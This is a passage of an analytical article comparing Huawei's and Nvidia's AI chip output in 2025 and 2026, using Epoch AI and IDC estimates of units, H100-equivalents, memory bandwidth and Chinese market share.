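Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is much more certain than the number of Ascend chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also roughly seven times as powerful on paper, so it will produce 23 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

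Even with large errors in the Ascend count, Huawei's output would be far below Nvidia's. With the adjusted total of 910,000 units, it would be about 2.5% of Nvidia's. With the 5 million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought possible given unlimited memory, it would be about 17%.

The estimate for Nvidia seems sound too. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 is equivalent to $356 billion a year. If 80% of that came from computing hardware, as in recent years, 5.9 million chips would have brought in about $48,000 each. Epoch AI's price range for the GB300 is $38,000 to $49,000, and the newer Rubin chips probably cost more.

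How far Huawei trails Nvidia depends more on the choice of measure than on the unit count, and the gap is smaller in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's mix of Ascends for 2026 would have about 8% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips if those were all B300s. Some will be Rubins, which have nearly three times the bandwidth of a B300, so the true share should be lower.

The comparison also leaves out part of each country's industry. In IDC's data, Huawei shipped about half of all Chinese designers' accelerator cards in 2025. Doubling Huawei's computing power to account for the other Chinese designers would still leave China below 8% of Nvidia's total, and the United States has other large designers, including Google and Amazon.

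The same check on 2025 supports Kessler's broader claim that Huawei's output would be very limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips that year were equivalent to 530,000 H100s. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, most of them considerably faster than an H100, so Huawei's output was less than 12% of Nvidia's. Even a forecast four times as high as Kessler's would have put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

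The unit count matters much more for questions about the Chinese market. By IDC's figures, Huawei supplied about 20% of the accelerator cards sold in China in 2025. If Huawei had supplied only 200,000 Ascends, its share would have been about 6%, and an official deciding whether to block sales of Nvidia's chips might reasonably have concluded that Huawei couldn't replace them.

Chinese AI companies also need to know how many chips they can buy. The Straits Times reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Huawei makes only a third as many as Epoch AI expects, it won't be able to supply DeepSeek's 160,000 before 2027, even if it sells the chip to nobody else.
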